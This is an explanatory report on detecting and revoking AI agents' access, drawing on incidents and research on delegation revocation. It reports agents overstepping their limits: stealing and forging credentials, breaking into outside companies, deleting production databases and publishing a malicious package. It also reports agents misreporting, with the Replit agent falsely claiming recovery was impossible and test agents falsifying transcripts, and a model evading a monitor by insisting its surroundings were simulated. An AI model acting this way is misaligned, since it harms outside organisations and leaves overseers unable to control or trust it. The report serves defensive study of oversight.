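OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems, which agents were now attacking. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

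The agents had been storing files in someone's account at another outside service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them during its own incident.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, treats this reply as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI is more cautious, saying the match made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then supplied stronger evidence, because its investigators had also found the Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

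The match depended on Hugging Face recognising credentials it had already disabled. A company that replaces a stolen key and keeps no record of the old one, not even a fingerprint, can't use this method to find out who took it. The name of OpenAI's package store might have led to OpenAI sooner, but OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name or whether an outsider would have recognised it.

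| Date | Who acted | What they cut off | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | OpenAI | The package store and the agents' credentials for it | An outage, then signs of a break-in |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face | Network access, then the affected credentials | Its own alerts and the recovered logs |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI | Running ExploitGym tests, then the test altogether | An alert about its own systems |
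| By 23 July | OpenAI | All known work using the main model's family | The continuing investigation |
| 25 July | OpenAI | All training and use of the main model and models derived from it | The continuing investigation |
| 29 July | OpenAI | One more version from the same family | Its discovery that this version was still in use |

Hugging Face protected itself first by revoking access. OpenAI didn't begin stopping the runs until six days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face. The revocation didn't protect anyone else during those six days, and OpenAI was the next victim.

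OpenAI also had trouble listing everything it needed to stop. The version it found on 29 July had little traffic, which may be why staff overlooked it. Cloudflare's staff similarly passed over four credentials that they thought were unused.

The attack continued after some of the agents stopped. METR found that many runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it doesn't know. Activity fell, but the remaining agents joined Hugging Face's private network that night and copied source code the next morning. On 19 July, agents using a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in OpenAI's package store, and used it to make themselves administrators. An operator that stops an agent therefore also has to look for credentials the agent left where other agents can read them.

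### What the operator can learn from its own records

OpenAI had the agents' own transcripts and messages, which Hugging Face lacked. Agents often posted on the board which credentials they had found and whether those credentials worked. An operator can learn more about what its agents have reached from such messages than from any list of permissions.

These records may not be fully reliable. Many agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. METR reports that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale. An agent could make a transcript show one command when it had run another. However, OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

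The two findings may concern different records, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publishing its own. An operator should still check transcripts against the logs of the services its agents used, because an agent that has altered its transcript may be unable to alter those logs. Tailscale, which makes the software behind Hugging Face's private network, describes an agent that switched off reporting from its own end of the connection. The machine at the other end still records the connection if the customer has enabled traffic logs (Tailscale, 2026).

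### Access that nobody delegated

The agents had access of several kinds, and OpenAI had given them only one.

| How the agents got it | Whose access it appeared to be | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI issued a shared credential for the package store | OpenAI's test agents as a group | OpenAI |
| They found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset | The 14 tokens' owners | The owners or Hugging Face |
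| They took credentials from production machines | Hugging Face's own services | Hugging Face, or the outside company that issued the credential |
| They forged tokens with a stolen signing key | Whatever identity the token claimed | Hugging Face, by replacing the signing key |

A search of Hugging Face's permissions would have found none for OpenAI's test agents. A delegation graph of those agents, had OpenAI drawn one, would have ended at the package store. Revoking every delegation in it would not have disabled the credentials the agents had found, stolen or forged. A propagation graph like Gligor's would not have recorded those credentials either.

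A pure capability system would have made the 14 copied tokens useless. But the agents also took control of programs running at Hugging Face, and whoever controls a program can use any capability it holds. That access would still have belonged to Hugging Face, so OpenAI still could not have revoked it.

Access lists had a different weakness. One of the stolen credentials was a reusable key for adding automated test machines to the private network. According to Tailscale, agents copied it to outside machines and used it to enrol 181 of them over several days, each with all the access of a genuine test machine. The network's list therefore showed the intruders as test machines. A reviewer looking for unfamiliar names might have missed them, but one who knew how many test machines there should be, or where they should run, would have had good reason to investigate. Replacing the key might not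 be enough, so the owner would also have to check that each enrolled machine had lost access.

The key was one of 136 in a single store that the agents had read. Tailscale recommends giving programs no long-lived keys. A test machine can instead prove its identity through the cloud provider that runs it, or send its requests through a proxy that adds the credential without revealing it. The proxy works much like the broker in Zhu and Wang's design. Tailscale sells such a proxy and says it would have prevented the agents from reading the 136 keys, but admits that most of its customers haven't looked at it yet.

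Neither method stops an agent from misusing a machine while the agent controls it. But the agent can't use the access from 181 other machines, and the owner can end the access by shutting down or rebuilding the machine the agent took over. Stolen access then depends on a link that the owner controls, as delegated access does when it runs through a forwarder.

### The 84 days in the Medicare case

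Only the resource's owner, or whoever issued the credential, can withdraw access that an agent has found or stolen. If the operator discovers the problem first, it has to stop the agent and tell the owner. Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion and ended it a week before OpenAI's message on 20 July helped to identify the agents.

The Medicare case took much longer. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

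Those 84 days include two delays. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out, depending on when in August it did so, and then between 10 and 40 days to report it. Better records of what its agents reach could have shortened the first delay. The second depended on OpenAI's decision about whom to tell and when, so neither an access list nor a revocable capability would have shortened it.

By August the agent had probably finished its task, so OpenAI may have had nothing left to stop. But others might still have been able to use any weakness or credential the agent had used. Unless the Australian side had already noticed the access, it had no reason to look for such a weakness or credential until OpenAI's report arrived.

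OpenAI published its plan for handling such incidents in late August, about two weeks before it reported the Medicare access. Under the plan, OpenAI aims to notify its own security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour by an agent. It also promises to settle who decides about notifying affected outsiders, but sets no deadline for telling them.

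## Agent actions that revocation could not undo

An agent can also do harm by changing something, for instance by deleting a database. Revoking its access afterward prevents further deletions but doesn't restore the database.

An action is reversible if someone can put things back as they were, for example by restoring a deleted file from the recycle bin. It is compensable if nobody can do that but a further action can make up for much of the harm. For example, an airline that has given away a passenger's seat can put them on the next flight, though they will still arrive late. An action is irreversible if neither is possible, such as when a stranger has already read confidential data.

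Whether an action can be undone depends partly on where it happens. A deleted database can be restored if the host keeps a separate copy, but people often don't find out whether it does until they need one.

### The Replit agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes programs from a user's instructions. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, Replit hosted both the app and its database, and Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days. He told it to freeze the code, and when he came back, it had erased a database of executive contacts.

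The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. In a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) says that he recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. The deletion was therefore reversible, but a user who believed the agent might have given up on the data.

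Lemkin's freeze was an instruction that left the agent's access unchanged. If declaring the freeze had also revoked the agent's permission to change the database, its deletion command would have failed. Revocation had to come before the deletion to make a difference.

Masad said an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, the one that a live service depends on. In a short review beforehand, a reviewer would have asked why an agent that was still building the app could write to live data. Lemkin might not have been able to do much about that access, because Replit began separating development and production databases automatically only after his complaint. Masad also announced better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

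### The PocketOS token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database. The founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before anyone had recovered the data. He says the agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

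The agent needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the volume with a single request. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Railway's side comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree about the request itself but differ on some of what surrounded it:

| | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
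|---|---|---|
| What the token allowed | Everything in Railway's programming interface (API) | Everything in the customer's account, the broadest of four levels |
| Whether narrower tokens existed | No | Yes, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious |
| Safeguards on deletion | None | None through the API, but a 48-hour undo period on the dashboard |
| Backups | In the same volume, so the deletion removed them too | They looked unavailable to the customer, and Railway kept others off-site |
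| What PocketOS got back | A backup three months old | All its data |

The last row differs mainly because Crane wrote earlier, but the disagreement over narrower tokens is more substantial. PocketOS had created its token to add and remove custom domains (web addresses), and Crane writes that he had no idea it could do anything else. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But managing the live service's domains would presumably have required a token with access to production, and Abdelwahab mentions limits on particular operations only for OAuth, which Railway intends for outside applications. Crane was apparently wrong that every token had full power, but a narrower token that he could have chosen might still have been able to delete the database.

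A review would have had to find both that the domain token could delete the database and that the agent could read the file containing the token. A list of who had access to the database might have shown the token but not the agent, because the agent got the token by reading a file, just as the helper got the reporting account's password.

A careful reviewer could also have learned that a deletion would be permanent. Crane himself quotes Railway's documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. *Postgress volume lost* is a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. In it, a Railway employee explains that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, that the API documentation said so, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the dashboard.

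Once the agent had sent its request, revoking the token could only have protected whatever else was in the account. To block the request, PocketOS would have had to delete the token earlier, perhaps as soon as it finished setting up its domains. Crane says the company would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. He says this with hindsight, but it is the best evidence in these cases that a review would have led someone to act.

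### Three months of bookings

Crane complained publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, so PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them.

Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, though Stripe was still billing them. This work compensated for the loss by replacing many of the missing records, but it couldn't undo the disruption to the rental companies that Saturday.

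Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reproduces Crane's 27 April post reporting that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026) confirms in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies say the data was restored. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used. The recovered database would have been as it stood on Friday, so somebody presumably still had to add the bookings that customers made or rebuilt over the weekend.

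The deletion turned out to be reversible, but Crane couldn't have known this from Railway's documentation. Railway described recovery as impossible in general and took days to confirm that it was possible in his case, so it would have been unwise to plan on it.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API could now be undone for 48 hours, as on the dashboard. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes and, under that rule, could have cancelled it almost at once. The change made such deletions far less harmful without requiring Railway to identify every customer whose tokens were too powerful. The delay protects a customer only if an agent can't use the same token to shorten it, which neither of Railway's posts addresses.

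### The package on 15 other systems

Replit and Railway could restore the deleted data because they ran the systems that had stored it. But an AI model that publishes software can affect machines whose owners have never heard of the model's operator.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the tests.

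One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, found a document with instructions for the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model published a malicious package there under the same name and waited for its target to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it.

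Anthropic later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. That is much less serious than 15 infected office computers. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the company's live database.

Ending the model's access would not have removed the package from any of these machines. Installing a package copies its files from PyPI to the computer, where the code runs with whatever permissions the installer has. The copy doesn't depend on the model's PyPI account or internet connection. A forwarder stops working when its owner cuts the link behind it, but an installed package has no such link. Each later stage needs its own remedy, often from a different party:

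| Who acts, and how | What that stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ends the model's session | More uploads, and the model's own use of stolen credentials | The package on PyPI and every installed copy |
| PyPI removes the package | New installations from PyPI | Copies already installed |
| The machine's owner wipes and rebuilds it | Malicious code on that machine | Credentials already sent elsewhere |
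| The security company replaces its credentials | Later logins with the old ones | Whatever the model had read in the database |

Uninstalling the package may not be enough to clean a machine. OSV's *MAL-2026-6415* (2026), an advisory about a different malicious package, warns that removing that package might leave behind other software it installed. It tells owners to replace every secret stored on the machine from another computer. After attackers put malicious code into two existing packages, LiteLLM and telnyx, PyPI (2026) worked with the maintainers to remove the affected releases and rotate tokens. Those steps can protect people who haven't installed an affected release, but anyone who has must still clean up their own machine.

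### How long there was to stop the model

The upload took one action, but Mythos 5 needed a long time to reach it. Anthropic's log shows that it reached the internet at action 30, had committed to the package by about action 70, and first published it around action 1,400. In between, it mostly tried to register an email address, and it also looked for a phone number and for money to pay for one. The full run of 1,881 actions took at least ten hours, so this delay probably lasted several hours. Cutting off internet access during that time would have prevented the upload.

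Nobody was watching for this behaviour when the incident happened. Anthropic later tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have caught it. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch such behaviour reliably.

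Anthropic's experiments also suggest why an instruction such as Lemkin's freeze is a poor substitute for revocation. The company replayed parts of the run and inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. These rates don't carry over to Replit's agent, which was a different system in a different situation. But an agent can't use a revoked permission, no matter how long ago it was revoked.

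A review of the test's paperwork would not have revealed the internet access, since both companies believed that the models had none. Someone had to try the connection. For Claude Opus 4.7, another of the models, a simple attempt from the test machine would have exposed the problem, because that machine had direct access. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found during the exercise, so a tester would also have had to find and try those. A list of Mythos 5's permissions would not have included publishing on PyPI, because it had no account there until it registered one, so a reviewer would have had to work out what a capable model could do with an internet connection.

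### Changes that only the victims could repair

The other break-ins also left changes behind. Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at a real company, and an internal research model planted a remote-control script on someone else's system. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had altered settings to make a system easier to enter.

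Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and identified the first three incidents the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Stopping the tests prevented new break-ins of this kind, but only the organisations could remove a script or restore an account. Neither of the two that Anthropic initially reached had noticed anything, so they could begin repairs only after it told them.

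Notification has to be specific to be of much use, because an organisation that knows only that an intruder got in must search everything. A record of the model's actions would let it look for a particular script or setting. Anthropic had full transcripts of these runs, so it was in a good position to provide such a record, but it doesn't say how much detail it gave each victim.

### Whether a review could have prevented the harm

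The PocketOS incident is the strongest case for reviewing access. The agent deleted the database with one request, and by the time Crane noticed, revoking access could not help. PocketOS would have had to cut the agent's access beforehand, and it had no reason to do so until it knew what the token could do.

But Crane could have reviewed a complete list of his company's tokens and still left the dangerous one in its file. Only withdrawing the token or moving it out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion, so the case arguably supports early revocation rather than review.

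The objection fits Replit well. Lemkin had spent nine days working with the agent on an app that used the database, so he probably knew that the agent could change it. He lacked a freeze that took this ability away. But PocketOS and Anthropic could have prevented the harm and didn't know that they needed to. PocketOS only had to delete one token, and Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found signs of internet access. Three publicised failures can't establish how common each problem is.

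Another problem with the objection is that a review can lead to changes other than revocation. If PocketOS had learned from a review that its backups were in the same volume as its data, it could have kept a daily copy with another company without revoking the token. It would then have lost at most about a day of bookings in the deletion, instead of having to work from three-month-old records. A test restoration would have confirmed that the copy worked and shown how long it took to restore.

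Undo periods and separate backups matter most when an agent needs its dangerous access. An agent that clears old test volumes has to be able to delete volumes, so a reviewer may find no excessive permissions to revoke. The agent may still delete the wrong volume. An undo period or a separate backup limits the damage, while revoking the permission would stop the agent from doing its job.

A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the actions that nobody could reverse. An operator can often protect against a database deletion by adding a backup, and let the agent keep its access. But a backup could not have helped Anthropic recall the package once it had run on strangers' machines. In that test, the operator needed to block internet access before the model started.

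## Experiments on withdrawing one delegation among several agents

Cutting off internet access before Anthropic's test would have affected only the model being tested. In a team of agents, one agent may have received the same access from two others and passed it on to another. An operator who withdraws one of those delegations has to decide which other agents should lose access.

### Recursive revocation in databases

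*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how System R, a database that IBM was developing, handled this problem. Anyone who creates a table in System R can let other users read or change it, and can also let them grant that right to others, much as Lampson's copy flag does. System R uses recursive revocation, which means that when someone withdraws a grant, the system also withdraws any grants the recipient made that depended on it, then checks the grants made by those recipients in turn.

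Griffiths and Wade define the right outcome as the state that would exist if the withdrawn grant had never been made, so the order of events matters. In an example adapted from theirs, a coordinator gives the helper permission to delete records at time 20. The helper passes the permission on to a second helper at time 25, and the owner separately gives the first helper the same permission at time 30. If the coordinator withdraws its grant at time 35, the first helper can still delete records because of the owner's grant. The second helper loses the permission, because without the coordinator's grant the first helper would have had nothing to pass on at time 25.

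The grant times also stop two helpers from keeping access by granting it to each other. When the coordinator withdraws its grant, each helper still seems to have the other as a source. But the second helper's grant to the first came after the first helper's grant to the second. System R therefore doesn't count the later grant as support for the earlier one, and both helpers lose access.

To revoke access this way, a system has to store who granted the access and when, as well as who has it. Without revocation, System R needed at most two rows for each user and table, one for rights the user could pass on and one for rights the user couldn't. Supporting revocation required separate rows for each grantor, with the time of each grant.

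Even these records were incomplete. If the same person made the same grant twice, System R kept only the earlier one. Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, showed that the system could then deny access to someone who should have it. Suppose the helper gets access from coordinator A and grants it to the second helper, then gets access from coordinator B and makes the same grant again. If A withdraws its grant, the helper's first grant should end, but the second should remain valid because B's grant supports it. System R had discarded the second grant as a duplicate, so the second helper would lose access. Fagin proposed keeping both grants.

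The basic mechanism lasted. Lecture slides from Purdue University's *The Griffith-Wade Scheme* describe it as essentially unchanged in database systems decades later.

### Why the reason for revoking matters

Operators don't always want recursive revocation. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* (Cramer and Casini) gives the example of an employee who moves to another job. The company should withdraw the employee's access but may want to keep the permissions the employee gave to colleagues. If the employee has abused the access, the company may want to withdraw those permissions too. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added non-cascading revocation to Griffiths and Wade's model.

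In 2001 Hagström and colleagues classified revocations by three choices, which Cramer and Casini summarise. Applied to the helper, they are:

| Choice | Milder option | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the helper's access from other sources? | It stays | It goes too, if those sources depend on whoever is revoking |
| What happens to access the helper passed on? | It stays | It goes too |
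| Can someone give the helper access again? | Yes, because the system only deletes the old grant | No, because the system adds a denial that overrides new grants |

The three choices combine into eight kinds of revocation. An operator containing a misbehaving helper would usually want the stricter option for each choice. If the system only deletes the old grants, another agent that doesn't know about the incident can restore the helper's access a second later.

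Cramer and Casini found that the effects of some of these revocations depend on incidental timing. Suppose the owner gives access to two helpers separately, then uses the strictest deletion on the first. The second helper should keep the access it got directly from the owner, but it loses that access if the first helper has just granted it the same access. A misbehaving agent could exploit this by granting its colleagues access they already have, so that they lose it when the owner cuts the agent off.

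In another of Cramer and Casini's examples, a user with the power to revoke other people's access deletes someone's grant, and the owner later learns that this user can't be trusted. Taking away the user's power doesn't restore the deleted grant, because the system kept no record of it. Their solution is to leave the grant in place and override it with a denial, which stops having any effect when the user who issued it loses the power to revoke.

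### VERA's rule for agents with two sources of access

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a preprint from August, consider teams of agents that share helpers. Their main example fits the repository team. The owner is the root of the graph, A and B are coordinators, C is the helper and D is a second helper:

- root → A → C → D
- root → B → C

Suppose A finishes its part of the job and withdraws its delegation to C. C still has a delegation from B, so C and D should both keep their access. A *tree cascade*, which cuts off the recipient and everyone below it, would remove both. This method works if every agent has only one source of access, but here it stops two agents that B still needs.

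VERA's rule compares two lists. The first contains everyone the root can reach by following delegations. The second contains everyone it can still reach without the withdrawn delegation. Agents on the first list but not the second lose their access. With *G* for the graph and *e* for the withdrawn delegation, the set of agents to remove is

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*})

where ∖ means "without". An agent is in this set only if every path from the root to it uses *e*. When A withdraws its delegation to C, both lists contain the root, A, B, C and D, so the set is empty.

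| Withdrawn delegation | VERA's rule removes | A tree cascade removes |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | Nobody | C and D |
| Root → A | A | A, C and D |
| C → D | D | D |
| A → C and B → C together | C and D | C and D |

A system can get the last row wrong even if it handles each withdrawal correctly on its own. If it compares each of the two withdrawals with the original graph, it finds that neither removes any agent, so C and D keep their access. In random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets of withdrawals they sampled. The system can avoid the error by updating the graph after the first withdrawal, or by removing both delegations before making the second list. Responders who withdraw several delegations in a hurry would depend on the system to do one of these.

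Revoking too much interrupts legitimate work. The opposite error, revoking too little, leaves an agent able to do harm, and it can happen when agents belong to different organisations. Suppose the only chain is root → A → C → D, and D belongs to another company. When A's delegation to C is withdrawn, both C and D should lose access. If the first company's cascade covers only its own agents, C loses access but D keeps it, even though D's access no longer traces back to the root.

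### How often the simpler methods went wrong

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They used seven fixed kinds of workflow and 18 variations on customer support, giving 25 combinations of workflow and input. They ran each 20 times, recorded which agent called which, and turned these records into 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one source of access. Eight had agents shared across organisations.

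They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation:

| Method | Withdrawals handled exactly | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% | None |
| Tree cascade | 35.7% | Cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another source of access |
| Cascade within one organisation | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed a border |

VERA kept the shared agent's access in all 320 cases. This result was almost guaranteed because Liu and colleagues used VERA's own rule to define the right answer. It confirms that their software applies the rule correctly, but it can't show that operators want that rule.

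The error rates of the other two methods are more informative, though they depend on which workflows the researchers chose to build. The 20 runs of each combination repeated the same situation, so the 320 cases probably represent only about 16 different ones. Liu and colleagues allow for this by treating the 25 combinations as their sample. On that basis, a tree cascade removed too much for an average of 46.9% of delegations (95% confidence interval 29.3% to 64.8%).

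They also extracted 47 graphs from other people's code, using 28 LangGraph applications on GitHub. Of these graphs, 31 contained a step with more than one predecessor. Most of the 47 had loops, which the method can't handle without further work. In the 18 without loops, a tree cascade gave a different answer from VERA's rule for 54.9% of the arrows. This suggests that sharing is common in real applications. But the arrows come from reading code and show only which step can follow which, not whether one agent gave another access to anything.

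### The list inside VERA

VERA revokes access, but much of its design consists of records that a reviewer would want. An organisation signs each delegation that its agents make, and the organisation that runs the receiving agent signs a list of every delegation that agent has accepted. Without that list, someone who wanted C cut off could leave out B's delegation and make it look as though C had lost its only source of access. In the tests, VERA rejected all 260 attempts to leave out a delegation, as well as 500 revocations signed by someone without the authority to make them.

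To check a revocation independently, a service also needs a signed roster of every agent that had access before the revocation. It then checks that each agent on the roster either was removed or still has a path from the root. The roster is in effect an access list, so an exact revocation that others can verify depends on a complete access review.

For a graph of 2,000 agents, working out whom to remove took about two milliseconds, and checking the signatures took just under half a second. Notifying every service of the revocation could take much longer, as it did for the tokens in Microsoft's cloud, but VERA leaves this to other software. Zhou and Zhang write that designs like VERA depend on coordination of state and the choice of revocation rules, among other things.

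### Whose access did C pass on?

VERA assumes that any one source of access is enough. If a company requires both coordinators to approve the helper's access, withdrawing A's delegation should remove C. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies need a different rule.

The assumption also leads to a result that A might not want. A may have given C access only so that C could pass it to D, and may now want D to stop. Under VERA's rule, D keeps its access because C still has access from B. Griffiths and Wade noticed this in 1976. In their system, whether D kept its access could depend on whether B's grant to C came before C's grant to D, and A could not see that order. They therefore let users label their grants. If A labels its grant to C, and C passes access to D under the same label, A's revocation removes D's access even if C still has access from B.

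Griffiths and Wade added labels to imitate Redell's capabilities, where each copy descends from one particular original. Gligor's graph of copies works the same way. Under this rule, the tree cascade's removal of D isn't necessarily an error. Its removal of C is still an error because it ignores B's separate grant.

Some recent designs for agents also tie each delegation to one chain. In *AgentCap* (2026), a service checks every link from the agent's token back to the root and rejects the request if any link has been revoked. If D's token came through A, D loses access when A is cut off, even though C also has a token from B. C could presumably use that token to give D a new one. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lets work already under way continue if the system switches it to a source of access that doesn't include the revoked grant.

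The distinction is especially important if C is the misbehaving agent. If A withdraws its own delegation, VERA will correctly report that no agent has lost access, because C can still use B's delegation. To contain C, someone has to review its sources of access and withdraw every delegation to it, including any that A doesn't know about. Liu and colleagues accept that operators may need to revoke all of an agent's access, for example when somebody has stolen its key.

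### Why a list of current access is not enough

An ordinary access review might not contain the information needed to revoke one delegation correctly. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from September, gives two versions of an example with two agents. In both, an organisation gives Agent 1 permission to export data, and Agent 1 passes that permission on to Agent 2. In the second version, the organisation has also given Agent 2 permission directly.

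- First version: organisation → Agent 1 → Agent 2
- Second version: the same, plus organisation → Agent 2

In both cases, the access list shows two agents that can export data. A full table of who can pass access to whom, directly or through others, is also the same. But if the organisation cuts off Agent 1, Agent 2 should lose access in the first case and keep it in the second. A reviewer who has only the list can't tell whether Agent 2 should lose access.

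Choi and colleagues prove that the amount of missing information grows quickly. Put the root and *N* agents in a line, and have each one give access to the next. Every party can now reach everyone after it. Any party could also have given access directly to someone further along, and these shortcuts wouldn't change who can reach whom. With ten agents besides the root, there are 55 pairs in which one party comes before the other. Ten of these are the links of the chain, which leaves 45 possible shortcuts. In general the number is

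*N*(*N* − 1)/2

Each of the 45 possible shortcuts may or may not exist, so recording which ones do takes 45 bits. The 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) possible histories all look the same in a table of current access, but each shortcut can affect who keeps access after a later revocation. A tester can find out whether a particular shortcut exists by revoking every other grant to the agent it leads to, then checking whether that agent still has access.

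Better reasoning can't make up for incomplete records. Suppose each shortcut is equally likely to exist or not, and a system keeps only half of the 45 bits of information about them. Another of the paper's results shows that the system's answers about a randomly chosen shortcut will be wrong at least 11% of the time on average, whatever method it uses.

Forty-five bits is less than six bytes, and the same formula gives about 62 kilobytes for 1,000 agents, so the records need little storage. The hard part is recording every grant when an agent makes it, including grants between organisations, and keeping the records where the software that enforces access can use them.

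A system needs fewer records if it allows agents to do less. If nobody ever revoked access, ten agents would need only ten yes-or-no entries, which is an ordinary access list. If each agent may have only one source of access at a time, the system only has to record that source, and a tree cascade is exact. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses this arrangement for agents that replace or copy themselves. Each new version has a single parent, and cutting off an ancestor cuts off all its descendants, except any that have since obtained a grant from an independent source. But under a strict one-source rule, the helper couldn't have access from both A and B, so it would have to stop work whenever its only source did.

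### Language models as record keepers

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could answer questions about access after a revocation. Each pair of test cases had the same current permissions, revocation and question, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both correctly, so one that always gave the same answer scored zero.

Four open-weight models (anyone can download their files) tried 16 pairs each. Given only a short extract from the record of events, three got no pairs right and the fourth got two. When the researchers also supplied the correct decision from a trusted source, three got all 16 right and the fourth got 15. Those high scores show only that the models used an answer they had been given. In a control where the researchers supplied a similar-looking but uninformative answer, all four models got no pairs right.

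The low scores don't show that the models reasoned badly, either, because the extract could leave out the grant that mattered. In all 32 of GPT-5.6's pairs, the two extracts were identical, so it couldn't tell the cases apart and got none right. When it was given the full history of grants and revocations, but not the answer, it got 30 right. An agent can apparently work out the consequences of a revocation if it has the records.

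Keeping those records was harder for the models. In another test, Qwen and Gemma, two of the open-weight models, read events in batches of eight and maintained their own notes between batches. They then answered questions about 96 pairs:

| Information at the time of the question | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |
| The full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
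| An exact record of the grants in force | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

An exact record would have fit within the space allowed for notes in every case, so the models didn't fail for lack of room. Some of Gemma's notes included a grant but omitted the earlier grant it depended on, a detail required to trace a cascade. In the cases where permissions expired, 30 of Gemma's 32 pairs of notes passed the researchers' checks, but Gemma still answered only 15 of those 30 pairs correctly.

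The experiments used a small number of artificial cases and few models, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a working system would fail. They are still a reason to keep grant records in ordinary software, outside the agents. A test of what happens when a model gets the answer wrong supports the same design. In each of two sets of 128 cases, Qwen attempted eight forbidden actions. All eight took effect when the system carried out whatever Qwen proposed, and none did when software checked each proposal against a trusted record of grants. The check stopped Qwen's mistakes from doing harm without improving its judgment of what it was allowed to do.

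### Cutting off everyone instead

An owner without these records can still cut off the whole team. In VERA's example, the owner withdraws the two delegations it made itself, to A and B, and all four agents lose access. The owner needs no record of what A, B or C did afterwards, as long as services check the whole chain at every use or all the agents' requests pass through links the owner controls. If C has its own entry on an access list, the owner also has to delete that entry or clear the list.

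Revoking access stops work. In the earlier example of automatic revocation, a needless outage cost the company $20,000, and the threshold for acting on an alarm was about 2%. If the company could cut off one delegation and reduce the cost of a false alarm to $2,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%. Good grant records could therefore let a company revoke access sooner, on weaker evidence. This works only if the alarm identifies the right delegation. When responders don't know which agents are involved, as OpenAI didn't in early July, the ability to stop just one of them is of little use.

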